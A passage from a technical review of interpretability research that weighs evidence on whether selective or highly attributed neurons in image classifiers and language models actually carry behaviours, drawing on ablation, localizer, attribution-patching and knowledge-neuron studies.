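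Morcos and colleagues zeroed units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity index. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, so selectivity hardly predicted damage. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative relationship came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. The index gives low scores to units with a little information about every class, but that can't explain these results, because using mutual information instead of the index gave similar ones.

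In their 2018 review, Barrett and colleagues concluded that units critical to the computation were as likely to have ambiguous responses as clear ones. If so, a list of selective units would include many unimportant units and miss many critical ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it lowers overall accuracy, but argued that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the *waterfall* class by 50 points.

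The overall figure hides this because it averages over all classes. Suppose a unit is active only on images of one class, and removing it reduces accuracy on that class from 50% to zero. With 365 equally common classes, overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or 0.14 points. Removing a perfectly selective unit can't lower overall accuracy much more than that, however much the network depends on it. With ten classes, the same removal would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, so this argument explains less of the CIFAR-10 result.

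For each unit, Zhou and colleagues therefore took the largest drop in accuracy on any single class. Selectivity predicted this drop well. The largest of 365 drops will look sizeable partly by chance, but the researchers also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units, and this damaged single classes less.

They then tried to predict which class each unit mattered for most. A simple classifier that used the unit's selectivity for every class was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. This is strong evidence that selectivity carries information about a unit's role. But the prediction was still wrong for more than 60% of units, so a unit's preferred class is an unreliable guide to what the network uses it for.

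Class selectivity may also be an unusually demanding test. Morcos and colleagues point out that they didn't measure selectivity for simpler features. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a 2018 experiment by Ukita in which removing units selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones. Grammatical number is arguably closer to a feature like this than to a class, since it is one of many pieces of information used in predicting a word.

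### Substitutes and silent units

None of the single-unit experiments can rule out that other units do the same job as the one removed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper on image classifiers, found that different units represent some features redundantly, which made the network robust to damage. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a 2018 experiment that removed units one at a time and then cumulatively. The single removals confirmed that selectivity was a poor predictor of importance, but the cumulative ones suggested that it was mildly beneficial. At least some of the selective units may therefore have seemed unimportant because others could replace them.

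Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, removed groups of units from four networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. For each class and layer, they divided the units into 16 equal groups using two measures: the difference between a unit's mean activation on the class and on other classes, and its mean activation on all images. They trained a linear probe on each group to see how well it identified the class, and they zeroed each group to see how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

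Probing and zeroing picked out different groups of units. Probes did well with units much more active on the class than on other images, and with units much less active on it. But zeroing the second kind had no effect on the network's ability to recognise the class. In all four networks, removing the units that were both most selective for the class and most active overall did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, this lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places for bookcases. For the junco, a small bird, the rank never fell by more than 60 places in any layer.

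Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes find many units that the network doesn't rely on. However, part of this pattern follows from zero ablation. If a unit is nearly inactive on pictures of juncos, zeroing it barely changes its activation, so it can't do much damage, even if the network recognises a junco partly because the unit is off. Testing whether the network relies on the unit being off would require switching it on.

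The same reasoning helps explain why average activity improved the predictions. Removing a more active unit takes away more activation, so average activity is a crude substitute for the activation factor in an attribution score.

### Training a network to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos took a different approach to the problem of substitutes. Instead of removing units from a finished network, they trained new networks with an extra term in the loss that rewards or penalises selectivity:

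$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat y_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first part is the usual classification loss, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. The second part contains the average class selectivity index, $\mu_{SI}$. Training reduces selectivity when $\alpha$ is negative and increases it when $\alpha$ is positive.

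In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before accuracy dropped back to its original level. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only around 2 points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, and the strongest setting reduced it to about 25% in the Tiny ImageNet network.

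The penalty might only spread each selective signal over several units, making each unit look less selective. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These combinations also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the penalty had not merely spread the signals out.

The experiment shows that an image classifier can do well without highly selective units, but an ordinary classifier may still use the ones it has, and removing them could harm it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity is important for learning during the first few passes through the training data, a period that Leavitt and Morcos hardly examined separately. Ablation remains the more relevant test of which neurons an existing language model depends on.

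### The language localizer

Early results from language models were also mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2019 study by Dalvi and colleagues, in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. They also cite work by Donnelly and Roegiest on the well-known "sentiment neuron", a unit that distinguishes positive from negative text in an older kind of language model. Removing it had no clear effect on performance.

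AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) provided much stronger evidence in *The LLM Language Network*. They ran the language localizer from neuroscience on 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 lists of twelve nonwords, and selected the units with the highest t-statistics for sentences over nonwords. They then ablated these units, between 0.125% and 1% of the total, in ten models. They evaluated the models on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which mainly test grammar, and on GLUE, which covers broader language understanding.

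AlKhamissi and colleagues measured the output of each transformer block, so a unit here is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer, not an MLP neuron. Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 of these units. The table gives the average score over the three benchmarks for five of the models.

| Model | No ablation | Top 0.125% | Top 1% | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
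| Phi-3.5-Mini | 77.7 | 54.9 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |

Ablating the selected units did far more damage than ablating random ones in all ten models. In Gemma-2B, ablating just 46 units reduced the average score by 24 points. Llama-3.1-8B was much more robust, and ablating its top 0.125%, or 163 units, reduced the average by less than 2 points. Because the experiment removed whole groups, units within a group couldn't compensate for each other. The models clearly use many of these units, and the remaining units can't fully replace them.

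It is less clear that the units matter *because* they respond to language. When AlKhamissi and colleagues tested them on new material, the units responded more strongly to sentences than to scrambled words and nonwords, and more strongly to ordinary language than to arithmetic and computer code. So the selectivity isn't an accident of the original 480 items. But sentences differ from lists of nonwords in vocabulary, grammar, meaning and predictability, and any of these could produce the response.

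The damage is also very general. When asked to continue *The quick brown fox*, models without their top 1% of units produced strings of nonsense, while models missing a random 1% usually continued the familiar sentence. With its top units removed, LLaMA-2-13B scored 51% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that ablating these units leaves a model unable to do any task presented in words, so they can't use ablation to separate language from other abilities, as neuroscientists can by studying patients with brain damage.

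The random units are also an imperfect control. The language units cluster in certain layers, while the random ones came from the whole model, and the researchers did not match the two sets by activation size. Ablating many coordinates in one layer, or coordinates with unusually large values, could do more harm regardless of what they respond to. A better control would use units from the same layers with similar activations but no preference for sentences.

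### Localizers for reasoning

The same approach worked less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed two more localizers from neuroscience. One is meant to find units for demanding mental work, and compares 100 hard arithmetic problems with 100 easy ones. The other is meant to find units for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. It compares ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or other record.

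In six of ten models, the average score on MATH, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, was lower after ablating the top 1% of arithmetic units than after ablating random units. The gap exceeded 1 point in only three: Phi-3.5-Mini (9.5 points), LLaMA-2-13B (3.2) and Gemma-1.1-7B (2.6). The LLaMA-2-13B result is weak evidence about mathematical ability, because the model scored only 29% before any ablation and guessing among the four options would score about 25%.

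The theory-of-mind results were just as uneven. In Mistral-7B, ablating the selected units reduced accuracy from 72.5% to 63.0%, compared with 69.0% for random units. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating random units did much more harm, reducing accuracy from 70.6% to 53.5%, compared with 66.8% for the selected units.

Averages like these can also hide a change in how a model answers. The questions are about an object that someone has moved, sometimes while another character was away. In Phi-3.5-Mini, ablating the selected units reduced accuracy on false-belief stories from 51% to 18% but raised it on true-belief stories from 86% to 98%. The model seems to have started naming the object's current location regardless of what the character knew. Ablating random units had almost exactly the same effect, so this isn't evidence that the model has a specialised set of theory-of-mind units.

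Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* by testing 11 language models and 5 vision-language models (which also accept images), with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They zeroed the top 1% of units from each localizer and compared the damage with that from zeroing random units or the 1% with the lowest activation. They measured the damage on three benchmarks for theory of mind and three for mathematics and related visual reasoning.

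Zeroing the top units did not hurt performance significantly more than zeroing the controls on any benchmark. On MATH, zeroing the bottom units hurt performance significantly more than zeroing the top or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, accuracy fell further when the researchers removed the units selected by the arithmetic localizer than when they removed those selected by the theory-of-mind localizer.

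Taken at face value, these results count heavily against using localizers to find the units behind a reasoning ability. But the results have several possible explanations, which place the fault in different steps of the argument.

One possible explanation is that the localizers failed to find selective units. With only ten stories of each kind, chance strongly affects the ranking, and choosing the top 1% always produces a list, even if no units are selective. Jamaa and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets of stimuli.

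Sample size can't be the whole explanation, because AlKhamissi and colleagues used 100 problems of each kind for arithmetic and still got mixed results. The problem may be the contrast between their hard and easy problems. The hard ones used numbers between 100 and 200 and the easy ones used numbers up to 20, so a unit that responds to three-digit numbers would score highly even if it had nothing to do with difficulty. There is no reason to expect such a unit to help with geometry or probability.

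The researchers may also have looked at the wrong units. Jamaa and colleagues suggest examining activations inside each block as well as block outputs. An MLP neuron's output vector can be spread over every coordinate of the residual stream. If a neuron adds a vector of length 1 evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each one changes by only 1/64. A perfectly selective neuron could then leave every coordinate looking unselective, so the negative result may not carry over to MLP neurons. However, the language localizer also used block outputs and produced large effects, so these units can be informative.

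Zeroing might explain why ablating the bottom units did surprising damage. Residual stream coordinates can be negative, so if the ranking kept the sign, the "lowest" activations would include large negative ones, and setting those to zero would be a big change. Units at the bottom of a signed contrast may also be highly selective for the control condition. In either case, they would be poor examples of units the task doesn't involve. Ranking by absolute value would avoid the problem, as would replacing each activation with its value on a matched input, which usually makes a smaller and more natural change.

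Another possibility is that the units carry the right signal but have substitutes outside the top 1%. That could explain why removing the top units did so little, but not why removing the arithmetic units damaged theory of mind more than removing the theory-of-mind units did. A general effect seems a more likely explanation for that. Jamaa and colleagues scored the answers the models generated, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the given options. A damaged model that could no longer follow the answer format would therefore lose marks under Jamaa and colleagues' scoring even if its reasoning were intact.

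Han and colleagues mention another localizer study, published in 2026, that found neurons responding to contrasts for several forms of reasoning. It didn't test whether the models use those neurons, so it supports only the first premise. The importance of those neurons remains an open question, because the earlier reasoning localizers predicted so little damage.

### Neurons for particular languages

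Research on language-specific neurons avoids some of these problems. LAPE, an entropy score from Tang and colleagues, ranks MLP neurons instead of block outputs and uses large amounts of text in each language, whereas the localizers used between 20 and 480 items. The usual test, predicting more text in the same language, is also much closer to the comparison used to select the neurons than a mathematics exam is to a comparison of hard and easy sums.

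When Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons that LAPE had selected for a language, the model became worse at predicting text, mainly in that language. This is better evidence that the model depends on those neurons for that language than general damage would be, because removing an arbitrary set of important neurons should harm all languages. They could also influence which language a model wrote in by activating some sets of neurons and deactivating others, which suggests that later layers use these neurons' activations to determine the output language.

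The finding doesn't hold for every language and model, since altering LAPE's English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B did not harm English predictions. Ablation also doesn't show whether a "Chinese neuron" responds to the language or only to its characters, because removing it could harm predictions of Chinese text in either case.

Mondal and colleagues (2025) ran a more practical test in *Language-Specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They examined whether these neurons could help Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo do better in languages for which the models had little training data. They identified the neurons with LAPE and with a simpler activation threshold, then intervened on them, including by fine-tuning only those neurons. The interventions did not improve performance in those languages on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, or XQuAD, which tests reading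 comprehension.

This result is compatible with the damage that Tang and colleagues found. A neuron may be necessary for producing fluent Swahili without helping the model draw inferences from Swahili text. If the model does most of that reasoning with neurons that all languages share, a score designed to find neurons that differ between languages will exclude them. If the model never learned enough of a language, no choice of neurons can supply what is missing. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the importance of language-specific neurons for predicting text, but good evidence against assuming that they also control performance on other tasks in the same language.

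## Do highly attributed neurons carry the behaviour?

An attribution score includes an estimate of the neuron's effect on the output, so it is more direct evidence of importance than a selectivity score. But it is still an estimate, for one output quantity and one set of inputs. To conclude that the top-ranked neurons carry a behaviour, a researcher has to assume three things:

1. The estimated effects are close to the effects of real interventions.
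2. The ranking holds on inputs other than those used to compute it.
3. The output quantity captures the behaviour.

Ablating the top-ranked neurons on the inputs used to compute the attribution scores, and measuring the same output quantity, tests only how accurate the scores are as estimates. A ranking could pass that test and still depend on how the prompts are worded, or give high ranks to neurons that affect the answer without taking part in the ability under study.

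### Comparing estimates with interventions

Zhang, Zheng and Wang found through exact measurements that attribution patching needs far more correction for factual recall than for subject–verb agreement. But they measured neurons one at a time, whereas researchers usually draw conclusions about top-ranked neurons as a group.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, tests rankings on groups. The tester keeps the $k$ highest-ranked components of the model, replaces the activations of all the others with their values on the alternative input, and measures the logit difference between the two answers, $F_k$. Faithfulness is then

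$$\text{Faith}(k) = \frac{F_k - F_0}{F_{\text{all}} - F_0}$$

where $F_0$ is the logit difference with every component replaced and $F_{\text{all}}$ is the normal one. If the difference is normally 4, falls to −4 when everything is replaced and is 2 when only the top 1% is kept, faithfulness at 1% is 6/8, or 0.75.

The benchmark score is the area under the faithfulness curve as the share of components kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. A ranking that restores normal behaviour with very few components scores about 1. A random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness stays near zero until the tester keeps more than half the components. Scores can exceed 1 because some components oppose the correct answer. When a ranking puts these components last, leaving them out makes the model prefer the correct answer more strongly than usual.

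Arora and colleagues compared Matryoshka Attribution, their method for learning a ranking, with many existing methods on the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task. The components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks. On the validation set, attribution patching averaged 0.46, integrated gradients with ten steps averaged 1.30, and Matryoshka Attribution averaged 2.06.

They also swapped components one at a time and ranked them by the measured effect. This ranking has no approximation error, but it averaged only about 1.15, less than integrated gradients. For indirect-object identification in Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.42, while integrated gradients scored 1.52. This could be because some components have substitutes, so swapping one alone has little effect, as with each of the six *an* neurons. Accurately estimating each component's effect is therefore not enough to find the right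 group.

### The same test on neurons

Arora and colleagues extended the benchmark to MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate unit. They used four subject–verb agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks (addition, hours, months and weekdays).

They also added a measure called compactness. The benchmark score gives little weight to small groups of components, because the step from 50% to 100% makes up half of the range. Compactness is how often the model still prefers the original answer, averaged over group sizes on a logarithmic scale, so going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 1% to 10%.

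The table gives averages over the four tasks of each type. The learned mask comes from an older method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses gradient descent to learn which neurons to keep, with a penalty for keeping many. The last row is a version of Matryoshka Attribution that trains more often on small groups.

| Ranking | Benchmark score, agreement | Benchmark score, arithmetic | Compactness, agreement | Compactness, arithmetic |
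|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 1.77 | 1.21 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| AttnLRP | 1.92 | 1.34 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.81 | 1.13 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Learned mask | 6.05 | 3.48 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 6.50 | 5.94 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka, small groups | 4.66 | 3.13 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

All the gradient methods did far better than a random ranking, so their top-ranked neurons carry much of the information that determines the answer. Each method used about 5,000 backward passes, so computing time doesn't explain the differences between them.

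The learned rankings score very high on the benchmark, but their training rewards almost exactly what the benchmark measures, which gives them an advantage. A score of 6.5 means that the kept neurons push the model towards the correct answer, on average, more than six times as strongly as the whole model does. Such a set of neurons is useful for strengthening a behaviour, but it is a poor description of how the model normally produces it.

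Integrated gradients did about as well as the best learned ranking at finding a small group of neurons that preserves the answer. The older learned mask did badly at this, despite its high benchmark score. A researcher who chose a method by benchmark score alone could therefore pick one that is poor at finding such groups.

### Where a single gradient fails

When Arora and colleagues ranked whole attention heads and MLP blocks on the same eight tasks, attribution patching and integrated gradients scored almost the same on the agreement tasks. But on all four arithmetic tasks, attribution patching scored 0.14, slightly worse than random, while integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20.

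Swapping a whole MLP block changes thousands of activations at once, so the gradient at the original input may predict the effect poorly. The gradient may even have the wrong sign, which would put a helpful block at the bottom of the ranking. Consistent with this, the weaker gradient methods differed from Matryoshka Attribution much more on MLP blocks than on attention heads.

Results on the benchmark's own addition task support the same conclusion. The signed version of attribution patching scored 0.26 there, but AtP scored 0.95. Kramár and colleagues rank by absolute value in AtP. This may explain the difference, because a helpful block with the wrong sign would still rank near the top.

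Attribution patching didn't fail in this way on individual neurons. Its benchmark scores for arithmetic were slightly higher than those of integrated gradients, and it fell behind only on compactness (0.34 against 0.52). It likely did worse there because it takes the gradient with every other neuron at its normal activation, while a test that keeps few neurons replaces the activations of almost all the others. Integrated gradients also samples states between the two inputs, which are closer to the test conditions.

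Good results on eight tasks don't guarantee good results on others. Arora and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues about attribution methods that are complete and linear, which include integrated gradients. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of functions are the sums of its scores for each function. The proof shows that such methods may predict a model's response to a changed input no better than guessing, but not that these failures are common in language models. On the neuron tasks, integrated gradients never scored below 0.99, about four times the random score.

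### Testing neurons on other tasks

The benchmark uses new examples of the same task, so it doesn't test whether a ranking holds for different tasks that need the same ability. Han and colleagues tested this on 46 tasks in four domains: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. They chose these domains because each relies on a different network in the human brain.

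Each task consists of minimal pairs. One pair changes 86 + 15 to 86 + 16. In another, Ali has just won a competition in one version and lost it in the other, so the answer to how Ali feels changes from joyful to sad.

Han and colleagues computed attribution patching scores for MLP neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, at the last token before the answer. They included a task only if the model answered both versions correctly in at least 60% of the task's pairs, and they computed scores only from the pairs where it did so. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

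They then measured the Jaccard overlap of the selected sets, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If the sets are equal in size, two tasks share about 23% of their selected neurons within a domain and about 6% across domains. Random sets of this size would share only 0.1%, so even tasks in different domains shared far more neurons than expected by chance. Some of these shared neurons may help with many kinds of question.

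The separation was clearest among the highest-ranked neurons. When the researchers selected 5% of neurons instead of 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them.

Overlap shows only that the estimates are similar, so Han and colleagues also intervened. They ran the model on one task and replaced the activations of neurons selected for a different task with those neurons' values on the alternative version of the problem. For example, they could run a question about computer code and give the neurons selected for addition the values they have when the code produces a different output. They never tested neurons on the task used to select them.

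Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were in different domains. This comparison is better controlled than one with random neurons, because both groups contain the same number of neurons and both have high attribution scores for some task. General damage therefore can't explain the difference.

The table shows the average loss of accuracy for neurons selected in each domain.

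| Domain of selected neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has the most tasks and so supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairings. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the average to about 19. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 was not statistically significant ($p = 0.074$).

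The loss also depends on the intervention, because swapping in values from the alternative problem supports the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, these swaps reduced accuracy within domains by 5.6 to 32.9 points, depending on the domain. Zeroing the same neurons reduced it by only 1.5 to 8.5 points, and mean ablation by 1.8 to 8.0. In every case, accuracy still fell more within domains than across them. The selected neurons therefore help determine which answer the model gives, but the model can often answer correctly without them.

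### Reasoning, wording or answers

Tasks in the same domain share features unrelated to reasoning. For instance, the physical tasks mention objects and materials, and seven of the nine share a template with two worked examples. The selected neurons might therefore be responding to a prompt's subject or format instead of contributing to the reasoning.

To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). It answered both versions correctly for 77% of language pairs but only 3% to 9% of pairs in the reasoning domains, where guessing would give 25%. Its reasoning scores were below chance because it usually gave the same answer to both versions.

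If wording alone produced the separation, it should also appear in GPT-2. In GPT-2, overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant, so GPT-2 had little separation between the kinds of reasoning it couldn't do.

This control would be more convincing if GPT-2 differed from the other models only in its ability to reason, but it is also roughly 200 to 1,000 times smaller, so it may represent the subject of a prompt less distinctly. A model that gives the same answer to both versions of a prompt may have few neurons whose activations reflect the relevant difference.

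Han and colleagues tested the role of wording more directly by predicting the overlap between two tasks from whether they belong to the same domain and how similar their prompts are. Domain still predicted overlap after they accounted for similarity. The standardised coefficient for domain was between 0.38 and 0.47 when they measured similarity from the words alone, but only 0.14 when they used sentence embeddings, which represent a sentence's meaning numerically. Similar prompts may therefore explain much of the overlap within domains, though not all of it.

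The neurons might also help choose between answer words without doing any of the reasoning. The researchers scored them just before the answer, where a neuron can promote an answer token directly. Several arithmetic tasks have numerals as answers, and several social tasks ask about pleasant or unpleasant feelings. A neuron that promotes particular numerals could therefore matter in more than one arithmetic task even if other neurons did the calculation. Researchers could test this by mapping the answers to arbitrary letters and checking whether the same neurons still matter.

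Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B an open-ended question about how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. Zeroing language neurons caused grammatical errors but left the physics correct, while zeroing physical-reasoning neurons did the reverse. An answer with several sentences can't depend only on the choice between two words, so this is some evidence against the answer-word explanation. But it is a single question, and the researchers zeroed 5% of neurons to make the effects visible. At that threshold, swapping neurons in the same model reduced accuracy on tasks in other domains by almost 17 points, so these larger groups are much less specific.

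### How this differs from the reasoning localizers

These results look much better than those of the reasoning localizers, where removing the selected units often did no more harm than removing controls, as in the tests by Jamaa and colleagues. But the experiments differ in almost every respect, so the comparison doesn't show that attribution works for reasoning and selectivity doesn't.

| | Reasoning localizers | Attribution patching on 46 tasks |
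|---|---|---|
| Unit | Coordinate of the residual stream | MLP neuron |
| Share of units ablated | 1% | 0.1% |
| Ablation | Zero | Value on the alternative problem |
| Contrast | Hard and easy sums, or stories about beliefs and outdated records | Two versions of a problem with different answers |
| Size of the selection data | 10 or 100 items per condition | 204 to 2,664 pairs per task, before filtering |
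| Largest model | 90 billion parameters | 123 billion parameters |
| Test | Separate benchmarks | Minimal pairs from other tasks |

The contrast alone could account for much of the gap. A neuron that helps determine whether the model answers 101 or 102 might be just as active on easy sums as on hard ones. The arithmetic localizer would then miss it even if the researchers had looked at MLP neurons.

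Comparing the 25.9-point loss with the localizer results exaggerates attribution's advantage, because the gap is much smaller when both methods are tested with zero ablation. When Han and colleagues zeroed the neurons for each of three reasoning domains in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy in that domain fell by 1.5 to 6.2 points. In the three models where AlKhamissi and colleagues found a clear effect on mathematics, zeroing the selected units reduced performance by 2.6 to 9.5 points more than zeroing random units. There is still better evidence of specificity for attribution, since zeroing the neurons for one reasoning domain lowered accuracy in other domains by no more than 0.7 points.

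Han and colleagues also did not test a selectivity baseline, which would have meant ranking the same MLP neurons by the difference in their activations alone and repeating the swaps. Attribution patching multiplies that difference by a gradient, so the experiment can't show how much the gradient added. A simple selectivity score might have worked nearly as well on the same minimal pairs.

### Changing an answer and storing a fact

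Even a perfect estimate of a neuron's effect can support the wrong conclusion if the measured output doesn't match the claim. The dispute over knowledge neurons is about this mismatch. Dai and colleagues showed that manipulating these neurons could change a model's factual answers, and took this as evidence that the neurons store the facts.

The objection is that an intervention can change a model's answer without changing a stored fact. If suppressing a neuron makes a model less likely to output *Paris* after *The capital of France is*, the neuron might store the fact, but it might also promote city names in general, or any word that often appears near *France*. Suppressing it would make *Paris* less likely in all three cases.

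Finding neurons that control which word comes next is not enough to show that they store knowledge. Yao and colleagues used similar attribution and intervention methods to find neurons that make a model produce *are* instead of *is*. This effect on subject–verb agreement doesn't show that the neurons store a fact about the sentence's subject, such as keys.

A stronger test would check other answers that depend on the fact. If a researcher changed the stored capital of France to Lyon, the model should also answer differently when asked which country has Paris as its capital, or which French city is the seat of government. It should still place the Eiffel Tower in Paris. If the intervention changes only the model's completion of the original sentence, or changes everything associated with Paris, that would be evidence that the neurons do not store that particular fact.

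There is also evidence that finding which components matter for recalling a fact doesn't identify where to edit it. *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) describes work by Meng and colleagues that used causal tracing, which tests components by intervening on their activations. That work found that MLP layers near the middle of a model are crucial for recalling facts. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, in which the places causal tracing identified often did not match the weights that could change the fact.

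Yu and colleagues also tested highly attributed neurons, scoring them with the same kind of integrated gradients that Dai and colleagues used. They fine-tuned three small models (125 to 560 million parameters) on fact-checking, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on commonsense questions. For each input, they zeroed the 100 MLP neurons with the highest scores and checked whether the prediction changed.

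On fact-checking, zeroing the top-ranked neurons changed about a third of predictions in two of the models, while zeroing random neurons changed fewer than 1%. On sentence inference, about 5% changed in the same two models. In the third model, and on commonsense questions in all three, fewer than 1% changed, about the same as with random neurons. So some predictions depended on the top-ranked neurons, but most did not change without them.

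Yu and colleagues conclude that much of the models' knowledge lies outside MLP neurons. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because 100 neurons are at most about 0.3% of the MLP neurons in these models, and the remaining MLP neurons may carry the same information. The tasks also have only a few possible answers, so a model can lose information without changing its answer.

Their sufficiency test is even harder to interpret. They kept only the highest-ranked neuron and zeroed all the other MLP neurons, and between 65% and 89% of predictions stayed the same. But keeping one random neuron worked equally well, so the test doesn't show whether the ranking was right. The models may have relied on attention, or often defaulted to the same answer.

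Supporters of knowledge neurons can reasonably reply that a fact may be spread over many neurons, so removing a few could leave the answer unchanged even if each of them stores part of it. This possibility makes negative results like those above weak evidence against storage, but it also makes the claim harder to test.

The other option is to claim only that a neuron helps retrieve a fact, not that it stores the fact. Han and colleagues cite Dai and colleagues' work as evidence that some neurons specialise in *retrieving* knowledge. A neuron can do this by, for instance, passing on information about France that a later layer uses to produce *Paris*. Attribution scores based on the probability of the correct answer suit this claim much better, since they measure whether a neuron helps the model produce the answer when asked. Even then, the researcher needs to test the neuron on paraphrases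 and other facts, or a neuron that promotes capital cities in general could be mistaken for one that retrieves the capital of France.

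## Both kinds of score tested on the same model

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that tested selectivity or attribution separately, on different models, units and tasks. A direct comparison ranks the same units in the same model with both kinds of score and runs the same test on the units each kind selects. Shilov and colleagues ran a large such comparison of eight scores on the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B.

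### Searching for groups without choosing a task

Shilov and colleagues looked for neurons that repeatedly become influential together, and only then asked what those neurons do. Researchers usually start with a behaviour, such as subject–verb agreement, and look for the neurons behind it. The study used ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues computed activation times gradient at the last token, using the log-probability of the model's most likely next token as the output quantity. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer except the last two layers.

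Two neurons that are often in the top five will sometimes appear there together by chance. If each appears on 1% of ten million prompts, they should appear together on about 1,000. The researchers linked two neurons only if they appeared together at least eight standard deviations more often than expected, which is roughly 1,250 prompts in this example. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the network of links into groups. They ran it at six settings, some favouring small groups and some large ones, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They also set aside 17 always-on neurons, which were in the top five on more than 20% of prompts.

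The researchers tested the groups on ten million new prompts, zeroing neurons at the last token only. A group explains a prompt if it meets three conditions within the same set of layers:

- Zeroing the group changes the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Keeping the group and the always-on neurons, and zeroing the other MLP neurons in those layers, changes it by at most 0.2.
- Zeroing everything in those layers except the always-on neurons changes it by at least 0.7.

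Some group met all three conditions in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, in at least four layers on 8.7%, and in at least twelve on 3.3%. The word "explains" somewhat overstates the result, because attention and the other MLP layers still work normally. The remaining prompts may also depend on small groups that the method can't find, such as groups whose neurons act at different token positions.

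Many of the groups complete common phrases or suppress a particular word. Others copy names from earlier in the prompt, close parentheses or add numbers. One group of nine neurons determines whether the model continues *there* with *is* or *are*. Removing those neurons changes the model's preferred continuation of *Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there* from *are* to *is*.

### Redundancy in the *an* group

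The six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after *an* belong to one of these groups. The full group explained 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in *an*, so its role is unusually specific.

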